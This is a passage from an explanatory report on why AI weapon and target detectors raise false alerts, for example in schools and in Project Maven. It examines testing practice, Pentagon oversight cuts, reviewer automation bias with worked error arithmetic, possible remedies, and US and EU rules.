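The best example of good practice in the National Academies' account is Project Maven. Vendors supplied their own test results, but the Maven team also tested each model on images that the vendors had never seen. In 2019 or 2020, an updated vision model did worse than the version already in use, and did worse again on further test images. People in the field needed the update immediately, but the team held it back rather than assume that its test was faulty. The team then learned that the vendor had lost several key data scientists and that their replacements had not tested the update properly.

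The account may be flattering, since the committee included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who later built on Maven's test methods as head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. But it gives a specific case in which testing on withheld data stopped a bad model. Such testing can only catch failures under the conditions the data includes, and Maven's models still did far worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan.

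In December 2024 the Pentagon filled much of the gap in guidance with a manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which requires an independent test set that developers never see. The set must represent real operations, include conditions unlike those in training and have "no common instance" with the training data. Read literally, that phrase rules out the identical images in HERIDAL but not two frames filmed a thirtieth of a second apart, so testers would still need to reserve whole recordings for the test set. The manual does not cover generative AI, because the test procedures weren't mature enough.

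Written rules can still leave out whole categories of people. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an opinion article, argues that the Pentagon doesn't specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers, and that its tests don't check for protected emblems such as the red cross. The article proposes a pass-or-fail test that an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when an emblem is present. It bases its claims about these omissions on policy and cites no test results, so it doesn't show how often current models miss the emblems.

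The Pentagon has also shrunk the office that oversees such tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to shed what he called redundant and non-essential work. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the number of weapon programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

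In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials disagreed with the more alarming predictions about the cuts. They said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions but might not affect safety. The armed services run the tests themselves, and the office checks their work.

A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee those 173 programmes. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. That warning is based on staff interviews and covers weapons in general, so it isn't evidence that a faulty vision model has already got through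 testing.

Outsiders can also now see less of the test results. The office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026, and *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was ending them. A separate office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

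Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been trying to put AI into use faster. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, wants troops to have the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. Its January 2026 strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. In a June memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Gallego (2026). Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking how he would protect troops and allies if the new version compressed testing.

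There is a reasonable case for fast testing. In Ukraine, Maven's models improved only after developers retrained them on new images, and a year-long test process would have kept the worse models in use. The National Academies committee also wanted faster, repeated testing. But a retrained model can lose accuracy in conditions that the old one handled well. Maven's team caught the faulty update by testing the new version against the old one before sending it out.

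## Why do human reviewers miss them?

Vendors and armed forces rely on people to catch the false detections that get through testing. Reviewers stop most of them, but at Kenwood and in Oviedo the vendors' staff passed the alerts on. Reviewers usually judge the same unclear image that misled the model, with the suspected weapon already marked and only seconds to decide, so they aren't an independent second check.

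### The same picture twice

Omnilert's notifications can include enlarged images that highlight the suspected weapon, according to Matthews. Enlarging an image adds no detail, even when an object that was 20 pixels wide in the original frame fills the screen. A close crop can also leave out useful context, such as a music stand or friends sharing a snack.

For a false alert to get past review, the model and the reviewer both have to be wrong:

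P(both wrong) = P(model wrong) × P(reviewer wrong on the images the model got wrong)

The last term is usually higher than the reviewer's ordinary error rate. Suppose a school's cameras record 10,000 harmless scenes, of which 100 are ambiguous. The third column shows how often the reviewer would mistakenly see a gun if they looked at every scene.

| Harmless scenes | Model sees a gun | Reviewer would see a gun | Both wrong |
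|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 clear | 0.1% (about 10) | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 ambiguous | 50% (50) | 40% | 20 |

Across all scenes, the model is wrong 0.6% of the time and the reviewer would be wrong 1.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on less than one scene in 10,000. Both are wrong on about 20 in 10,000, because 50 of the 60 images that reach the reviewer are ambiguous, and the reviewer gets about a third of the 60 wrong.

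The reviewer in this example gives the model's report no weight, so the joint error rate would be about 24 times what independence predicts even if they judged each image without seeing that report. Any tendency to believe the model would raise the rate further.

Engineers know this problem from backup systems. Littlewood explains in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that if some conditions are harder than others, a system with a backup will generally be less reliable than it would be if its parts failed independently.

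*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies the idea to radiologists who use software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. If the radiologist and the software search separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both, but it can be negative if the software does best on the cases that people find hardest.

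In one worked example, which uses invented numbers of a realistic size, the software misses 10.4% of cancers and the reader misses 18.9%. Both miss 4.8%, compared with 2.0% if their errors were independent, because the reader misses 46% of the cancers that the software misses. Making the software ten times less likely to miss the easy cancers lowers the reader's miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%.

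Some evidence suggests that people and AI share blind spots. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites breast screening research in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. It adds that current reporting standards for clinical AI don't appear to require figures on how often both fail on the same case. Nobody appears to have published such figures for school gun detection.

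People and models don't make all the same mistakes, so they can work well together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that pairing them helps most when their errors are only weakly correlated, and cites clinical studies in which adding AI cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. People also recognise rotated objects that networks misidentify, at least when they have time to look. At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff passed an image that the district's own staff rejected within two minutes.

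### Five guns in a thousand alerts

Even a good reviewer will pass on mostly false alerts if real gun threats are rare enough. Suppose the software raises 1,000 alerts, of which 5 show real gun threats, and a reviewer passes on 95% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones. The reviewer would then pass on about 5 real alerts and 20 false ones.

Real alerts passed: 5 × 95% = 4.75

False alerts passed: 995 × 2% = 19.9

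Even after rejecting 98% of the false alerts, the reviewer passes about 25 alerts, and the police will find no gun threat on about four visits out of five. The assumed rate of 5 real threats per 1,000 alerts is consistent with Baltimore County, where fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached staff needed the police.

The reviewer's 2% error rate has to be measured on images that the software flags. If a vendor measured it on ordinary pictures of phones and bags, the true rate could be much higher.

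| False alerts the reviewer passes | False alerts sent on | Share of passed alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 19% |
| 10% | 100 | 4.6% |
| 33% | 328 | 1.4% |

Adding a second reviewer with the same 95% and 2% rates would raise the share of real alerts to 92% if the two made independent errors, because they would jointly pass 4.5 real alerts and 0.4 false ones. But the second reviewer sees only the images that the first one passed. If half of the false alerts among them also fool the second reviewer, about 10 remain and the share of real alerts is only 31%.

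### How sure should a reviewer be?

A reviewer who passes a doubtful image isn't necessarily making a mistake. If a missed gun is much worse than a needless police visit, they should pass an image even when it probably shows something harmless. The lowest probability of a gun at which passing it makes sense is

cut-off = cost of a needless visit / (cost of a needless visit + cost of a missed gun)

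If missing a real gun is 99 times as bad as accepting a false alarm, the reviewer should reject an alert only when the chance of a real gun is below 1%. If it is 999 times as bad, the cut-off is 0.1%. With 5 real guns in 1,000 alerts, the average alert has a 0.5% chance of being real, so under the 0.1% cut-off the reviewer should reject an alert only if the image makes a gun much less likely than average.

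Lowering the cut-off catches more guns but also lets through more false alerts. Psychologists describe this with signal detection theory, which treats the evidence for "gun" as two overlapping bell curves, one for real guns and one for harmless objects. The reviewer's cut-off is a point on the scale, and a common measure of it is

c = −0.5 × (z(share of real alerts passed) + z(share of false alerts passed))

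where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. A negative c means a tendency to report a weapon. The reviewer who passes 95% and 2% has a c of about +0.2. If the same reviewer, no better at telling guns from bags, lowers the cut-off to pass 99% of real alerts, c falls to about −0.5 and the share of false alerts they pass rises to 8.5%.

Per 1,000 alerts, that change catches an extra 0.2 guns and sends police about 65 more false alerts. Police make about 320 needless visits for each extra gun caught, and only about 1 in 18 of all the alerts they receive is real. The change is worthwhile only if missing a gun is more than about 320 times as bad as sending the police for nothing.

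The amount of evidence people need before they see a gun can also vary with the person in the picture. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* describes a simulation in which police officers and civilians decided whether people were armed. They made slightly fewer errors, and reacted faster, when an armed person was Arab than when he was White, as one would expect if they needed less evidence to see a gun in an Arab man's hand. The study didn't test reviewers of camera alerts, but a review team with the same bias could treat groups differently even if the software didn't.

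Vendors openly defend a low cut-off, as ZeroEyes did after the clarinet alert. If a needless visit does little harm, making 320 of them may be justified to stop a shooting.

The main objection to a low cut-off is that armed officers who expect a gunman are dangerous. If one needless visit in 10,000 ended with the police shooting someone, the chance of a shooting over 320 such visits would be about 3%. That risk alone wouldn't outweigh a life saved, but an alert can come too late to save anyone, as one might have at Antioch. The benefit of a low cut-off depends on how often an alert comes early enough to matter, and no vendor has published that figure.

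Alarm fatigue weakens the case further. Officers who have found nothing on 17 of 18 visits may respond more slowly or less carefully to the next alert. The needless visits would then also make real alerts less useful, and a fixed cost per visit doesn't include that loss.

The person who sets the cut-off also doesn't suffer all the consequences of a mistake. A student in handcuffs suffers much of the harm from a false alert, while a vendor may worry more about a gun it failed to report. Lawsuits could change that balance, since Omnilert now faces one over a false alert and another over a missed gun. A reviewer with a few seconds to decide probably doesn't weigh any of this and passes whatever they would be afraid to have rejected.

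### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence. It can make people act on a wrong alert, or fail to act because there was no alert. Researchers usually study the first kind of error by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

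People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust AI most readily.

Those rates don't measure automation bias directly, because they include people who rightly corrected a mistake. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, when guessing would give 2.5.

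*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier survey, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 survey respondents of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated shares were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

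The cadets also did much better in practice, with 77% correct against the other group's 52%. The adjustment accounts for this, but it can't show whether military training caused the remaining difference. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, perhaps because they distrusted the AI or were sure of their first answer. Ignoring a machine's correct advice can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode their combat system's correct identification when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

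*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger effects in a simulated drone task. In the first of two experiments, 135 people saw eight images of possible targets, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image then came back without its symbol, and they had to say which it had carried. A humanoid robot, which had told them it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with their answers at random.

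When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Those who gave in were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have followed the robot without being convinced. They had to judge the symbol from memory because it was gone by the time the robot spoke. Someone reviewing a gun alert can look at the picture again, so they should be harder to sway.

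Wrong confidence scores can change how people see an image without changing their decision. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared a suspect's face with three lookalikes, each with a randomly assigned confidence score. On a similarity scale of 1 to 7, they rated the face scored 98 at 4.2 and the face scored 84 at 3.2. But they picked each face as the culprit about equally often.

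In a second task, people most often picked whichever face came with a made-up record of similar crimes. Context may therefore sway a final decision more than a score does, and a soldier's costume might similarly affect someone reviewing a gun detection. However, most participants did badly on an attention check, so some may hardly have noticed the scores.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

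| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop overstates the harm somewhat, because the right suggestions probably helped and the comparison doesn't include readings with no suggestion. But other medical research also suggests that wrong advice misleads readers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

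Evidence also suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several of the studies reporting this bias had used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of it, or none.

None of these experiments tested people who review gun alerts. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, while a gun reviewer may see hundreds of false alerts for each real gun. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people showed more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A gun reviewer may therefore learn to distrust routine alerts, and the greater danger could be dismissing a real one. The experiments don't show how such a reviewer would respond to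 a rare image as convincing as the one of the boy with the clarinet.

### What reviewers never see

Someone who reviews gun alerts sees only what the software has flagged, unlike a radiologist in breast screening, who examines every X-ray and can find a cancer that the software missed. Reviewing alerts can therefore raise precision but not recall. If the software detects 80% of real guns and the reviewer passes 95% of those, the system reports only 76% of real guns.

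The reviewer's records don't include the guns that the software missed. The same log of 1,000 alerts with 5 real guns could come from a detector with a recall of 80%, which would have missed about one more gun, or from one with a recall of 50%, which would have missed five more.

Reviewers can also see only what the camera shows. Krebs argues that the benefits of drone video can hide its blind spots, and that the people on the ground have no effective way to correct a false picture of themselves. Analysts had eight hours of video before the Kabul strike, so haste can't explain every such mistake. In 2022 the Pentagon told the armed forces to review how they train image analysts, partly to reduce the effect of cognitive biases.

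Some well-known false alerts may still not count as errors, since Omnilert and ZeroEyes stood by how their systems handled the Kenwood and Oviedo incidents, respectively. If a vendor counted every alert its reviewer passed as correct, the software in the example with 1,000 alerts would be counted as right 25 times instead of 5, and by definition the reviewer would never have passed a false alert.

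If a vendor retrains its model on its reviewers' decisions, these mistakes can also get into the next version. Of the 25 images labelled "gun", about 20 would show something else. A real gun that the reviewer rejected would become an example of a harmless object, and guns that the software never flagged wouldn't be included.

Asking people to correct the labels afterwards may not remove all the errors. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. If a hurried reviewer labelled a clarinet "gun", that label could therefore stay in the training data and teach the model to repeat the mistake. A test that used the same labels would then count the mistake as correct.

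## What reduces the errors, and by how much?

No remedy eliminates false detections. Most remedies with a measured benefit either reduce recall somewhat or have worked only in conditions similar to those in training.

### More views, real and rendered

A detector that fails on rare views needs more of those views in its training images. In Venkat and Anjali's drone test, training on aerial images made a small detector about six times as likely to rank the walker among its top candidates.

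Filming every object from every side takes a long time, so developers often render extra views from a 3D model. Turning a digital pistol in steps of 15 degrees and viewing it from seven heights gives 24 × 7 = 168 pictures. The software can also draw the box that marks the pistol in each picture, because the file already contains the pistol's position.

Training on misleading poses may not reduce errors on new objects. Alcorn and colleagues retrained a classifier on the kind of misleading poses they had found. Its errors fell sharply on the objects used in that training, but it still misclassified most random poses of other objects. A developer who trains a detector on rendered images of pistols should therefore test it on pistol models that were not used in training.

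Rendered scenes can also be much easier for detectors than camera footage. In Zhu and colleagues' clothing tests, detectors missed almost no rendered figures in plain clothes but about 14% of real people, and random patterns affected detection only in the rendered scenes. Testing only on rendered people would have badly underestimated the misses and wrongly suggested that random patterns were a problem in real footage.

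Those figures concern testing. In training, a detector may learn the look of the rendering software. The sensible approach is to mix rendered pictures with real ones and test only on real footage. Developers also need to include ordinary views, since training on aerial images can make a detector worse at detecting people in frontal ones.

### Harmless objects and unarmed people in camouflage

Hard negatives are training images of harmless things that a model is likely to mistake for its target. For a gun detector, they would include phones held at hip height, clarinets held at the shoulder and empty-handed people in camouflage. A system's false alerts are a good source of hard negatives if someone labels them correctly.

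Suppose a training set shows 1,000 people in camouflage, 500 of them with a gun. As before, one of them is holding a blurred object of a kind three times as common in images with a gun as in images without one. The table shows what happens as the developer adds unarmed people in camouflage, assuming the model learns the new mix perfectly.

| Unarmed people added | Odds of a gun given camouflage | Model's answer for the blurred object | How strongly an object must favour "gun" to reach 0.7 |
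|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 75% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 500 | 1 to 2 | 60% | 4.7 to 1 |
| 4,500 | 1 to 10 | 23% | 23 to 1 |

Adding 500 pictures is enough to prevent this false alert at a threshold of 0.7. Lowering the system's output to 0.03%, the correct answer for a school, would take about five million pictures.

As the last column shows, after the largest addition a half-hidden pistol has to look ten times more like a gun before it triggers an alert, so the system will miss more armed people in camouflage. The retrained model would also be badly wrong at a battlefront, where the correct answer for the same object was 96%, so no single mix of training images suits both places.

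Kim and colleagues' tests of forest detectors give a rough idea of how much adapting a detector can reduce the errors. They adapted the detectors using images with labelled clothes, bags and other belongings, as well as about 3,000 frames with nothing to find. When asked to find people and all five kinds of belongings, the adapted GroundingDINO made about 80% fewer false "person" detections than the original, GLIP 97% fewer and OmDet-Turbo 48% fewer. All three also got better at finding real people, so the drop didn't come simply from flagging people less readily. The fourth detector, OWLv2, went from no false detections to 216.

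The adaptation also used thousands of new pictures of people, so the gain can't be attributed to the belongings alone. The gain also depended on which labels the researchers asked for. When they asked for "person" alone, the adapted GroundingDINO made 30% more false detections than the original. Hard negatives may therefore help most when the finished system has labels for them, such as "phone" or "instrument", as well as "gun".

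Rewording the text prompt can also undo the benefit. When the researchers replaced "person" with "hiker", the adapted GLIP's average precision for people fell from 68% to 21%.

### Agreement between frames, cameras and sensors

A system can wait for a second piece of evidence before it raises an alert. Dumitru and Spînu's check for fire and smoke has the best result so far for agreement across frames. It removed nearly all the false alarms with little loss of recall. But the test included only 25 harmless clips, and the check failed on one of them, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%.

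Frames from one camera tend to be wrong together because they share the same angle, lighting and background. A second camera's frames have less in common with the first's. Suppose each of three cameras films the same 10,000 harmless scenes and wrongly reports a gun in 100 of them. In the third column, 40 of those scenes contain an object that looks like a gun from every side.

| Cameras that must agree | False alerts if errors are independent | False alerts if 40 objects fool every camera | Real guns detected |
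|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 40 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 40 | 51% |

The second camera removes 60 false alerts instead of 99, and the third removes almost none. Meanwhile, recall keeps falling, because each camera detects only 80% of real guns and every one of them has to succeed. (The last column assumes that the cameras miss guns independently.)

A second camera should help most when an object looks like a gun only from certain angles. A phone seen edge-on has nearly the same outline as a pistol pointing at the lens, but from the side it is a plain rectangle. A clarinet held at the shoulder looks like a long dark tube from most directions, so a second camera would help less. Many school corridors have only one camera covering a given spot, and a rule requiring two cameras to agree would suppress alerts for every gun seen there. A school could have the system send an image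 to a reviewer when one camera detects a gun, and contact police directly only when two do.

Two different types of sensor share fewer errors than two ordinary cameras do. An infrared camera can rule out an empty coat, although it would still record the outline of a clarinet. But Zhu and colleagues' detectors used both visible and thermal images and still missed people in ordinary clothes.

Running a second model on the same image is a weaker check. In Venkat and Anjali's test, this kind of recheck raised recall but had no clear effect on false detections. Dong and colleagues also found that different networks tend to fail on the same views.

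### Leaving some cases unanswered

A system can also abstain when its confidence score falls below a threshold. Researchers judge this by coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and by the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold reduces coverage and should also reduce the error rate.

The invented figures below are for a detector naming 1,000 objects at a familiar site and 1,000 at a new one.

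| Lowest score answered | Familiar site: coverage | Familiar site: errors | New site: coverage | New site: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100% | 10% | 100% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 4% | 78% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 1% | 50% | 20% |

At the familiar site, skipping the least certain 40% of cases cuts the error rate to a tenth of what it was. At the new site, skipping the least certain half doesn't even halve the error rate, because many of the wrong answers have high confidence scores.

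Temperature scaling won't fix false threat detections in a detector that scores each label separately, because it leaves the ranking of objects by score unchanged. For any given share of cases answered, the system answers the same cases and makes the same mistakes.

Recent models differ greatly in how well they abstain. In Khazaie and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 usually declined to judge a person from their face, while Llama 3.2 Vision rarely did. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave its wrong answers such high confidence scores that requiring a score of at least 90% would have excluded none of its answers and left its error rate at 44%. Neither result measures the trade-off between answering more cases and making fewer errors for a gun detector at an unfamiliar school.

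Another method checks whether the input resembles the training images instead of using the confidence score. The software reduces each image to a list of numbers, measures how far a new image is from its nearest neighbours in the training set, and abstains if the distance is too great. This works best when the whole image is unusual, and less well for a clarinet in an ordinary school corridor. A real pistol at a rare angle might also stand out, and if the software abstained, the gun would be missed unless a person looked at the image.

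Someone has to review the cases that the software declines to decide. If Baltimore County's 9,500 cameras each checked one frame a second and the software referred one frame in a million to staff, the staff would receive about 820 referrals a day. Abstaining is easier for a weapon, which can not fire, than for a school alarm, where doing nothing can also lead to harm.

### A test grid

Developers can find many of these weaknesses before deploying a system by reporting its test results separately for each condition. A basic test of a gun detector might vary angle, distance, clothing, lighting and site. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for one combination of these conditions is below about 5%, a tester needs 60 independent trials without a miss.

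| Condition added | Values | Cells so far | Trials at 60 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | level, 30°, 60°, overhead | 4 | 240 |
| Distance | 5, 15, 30 metres | 12 | 720 |
| Dress | plain, dark coat, camouflage, costume | 48 | 2,880 |
| Lighting | daylight, dusk, indoor lamps | 144 | 8,640 |
| Site | five schools | 720 | 43,200 |

At one minute per trial, the full grid would take 720 hours, or 90 eight-hour days, for one object. Running it with a pistol, a rifle, a phone, an umbrella, a clarinet and an empty hand would take 540 days.

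A single school needs far less testing. Its front-door camera might have one angle, two relevant distances and two kinds of lighting, which makes 16 combinations with four kinds of dress. At 60 trials per combination, each object would take 960 trials, or 16 hours. The result would apply only to that camera, but the school doesn't need it to apply to any other.

A vendor selling to thousands of sites can test every pair of conditions instead of every combination. In the grid above, pairing every site with every angle takes at least 20 combinations, and a set not much larger could also include every other pair. Such a test might show that the detector performs poorly on camouflage at dusk, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when camouflage, dusk and an overhead camera are combined.

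In a large grid, even a good detector will fail in some cells by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing in each cell through bad luck, it will fail in about 36 of 720. Testers should therefore repeat the trials in the worst cells before concluding that the detector has a problem there.

### Teaching models to recognise protected emblems

The Geneva Conventions give three emblems, the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, special protection in war. An article in Just Security proposes building that protection into targeting software through a pass-or-fail test, which an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when an emblem is present. The article also recommends that regional commanders confirm, before a system goes into use, that its testers have accounted for local aid groups and civilian conditions. It recommends that the International Committee of the Red Cross set up a working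 group on training data and standards.

Aid workers often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, operate from secure compounds and keep in regular radio contact. From above, the emblem may be the main visible difference between them and an armed unit.

An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck or tamper with the training images. Just Security responds to this objection by arguing that the law already forbids misusing emblems and that one side's crime doesn't cancel the other's duty to protect civilians. That answers the legal objection, but a reliable way to avoid being recommended as a target would still tempt people to abuse it. The harm seems limited, though, because if the software doesn't recommend a strike, an officer with other evidence about the truck can still examine it.

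A more serious problem is that the camera may not record the emblem. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, a red cross one metre wide covers about three pixels by three. It would have to be six metres wide to span 20 pixels. An infrared image doesn't show that the cross is red, and a drone's camera can't capture one painted on a door from overhead.

Many aid groups also use their own logos, which don't have the legal status of the three emblems. Israeli forces struck a visibly marked World Central Kitchen convoy in April 2024. A test limited to the three emblems might not have covered the convoy's markings, and visible markings don't help if nobody acts on them.

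Training on emblems could also create a new shortcut. If most of the aid vehicles in the training images have emblems and most of the other vehicles are military, a model may learn to treat the lack of an emblem as evidence of a threat. Most civilians have no emblem, so the training set would need many images of unmarked cars, buses and ambulances.

### What American military policy requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, whose targets an operator selects.

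Both kinds must go through realistic testing, including against an enemy that adapts. Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a system's algorithms on new data. After the first operational tests, any further changes require appropriate testing to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. For a vision model, such a change could be a move from desert to jungle.

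The directive also requires a weapon to stop or get further input from an operator if it can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. This protects civilians only if the weapon detects that it has reached a limit, and a model that confidently mislabels a bus doesn't signal that it has reached one.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Among other things, the officials must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. A substantial change in the algorithm, the targets or the operating environment can trigger a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

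The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not require separate results for different angles, clothing or lighting, and it does not require any results to be published.

It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover software that only proposes targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader definition that treats the kill chain itself, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

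These requirements come from the January 2023 version. The June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

Congress could make some of the policy harder to change. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests.

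Just Security's article on emblems proposes a broader rule requiring the Pentagon to disclose every case in which a targeting algorithm was involved in harming civilians, even if the algorithm only advised a person. These disclosures would begin to fill the gap in the public record on Maven.

Rules also need people to apply them. Crootof notes that the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm after adopting a plan in 2022, and that it has since eliminated the posts. She cites research on American special operations, where missions succeeded more often as civilian harm fell. This correlation suggests that protecting civilians doesn't necessarily conflict with mission success, though it doesn't prove that protecting them caused the success.

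### Marketing claims and the EU's AI Act

The federal action most relevant to American schools concerns Evolv, whose walk-through scanners use electromagnetic fields and AI, not camera images, to search for concealed weapons. According to police, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through one in 2022 and later attacked a classmate with it.

The Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of exaggerating how reliably its scanners detected weapons. According to Undark, a 2024 settlement barred the company from making "unsupported claims" about its products and required it to let schools cancel their contracts.

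The order applies only to Evolv, but camera companies face the same basic rule against deceptive advertising. Vendors should be able to show evidence for a claim of 99% accuracy, but they have much less to prove if they advertise only "peace of mind." The settlement therefore gives schools some protection against false numbers, but not the error rates they would need to compare products.

The EU's AI Act goes further for the systems it classes as high-risk. Their developers must use training and test data that suit the intended setting, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and state that level in the instructions. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't specify the required accuracy, which has to be worked out for each kind of system.

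These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a targeting model like Maven's. A gun detector for schools isn't clearly covered by the high-risk rules. Their list of uses includes software that watches students for cheating in exams and several tools for police, but it has no entry for detecting weapons on camera.
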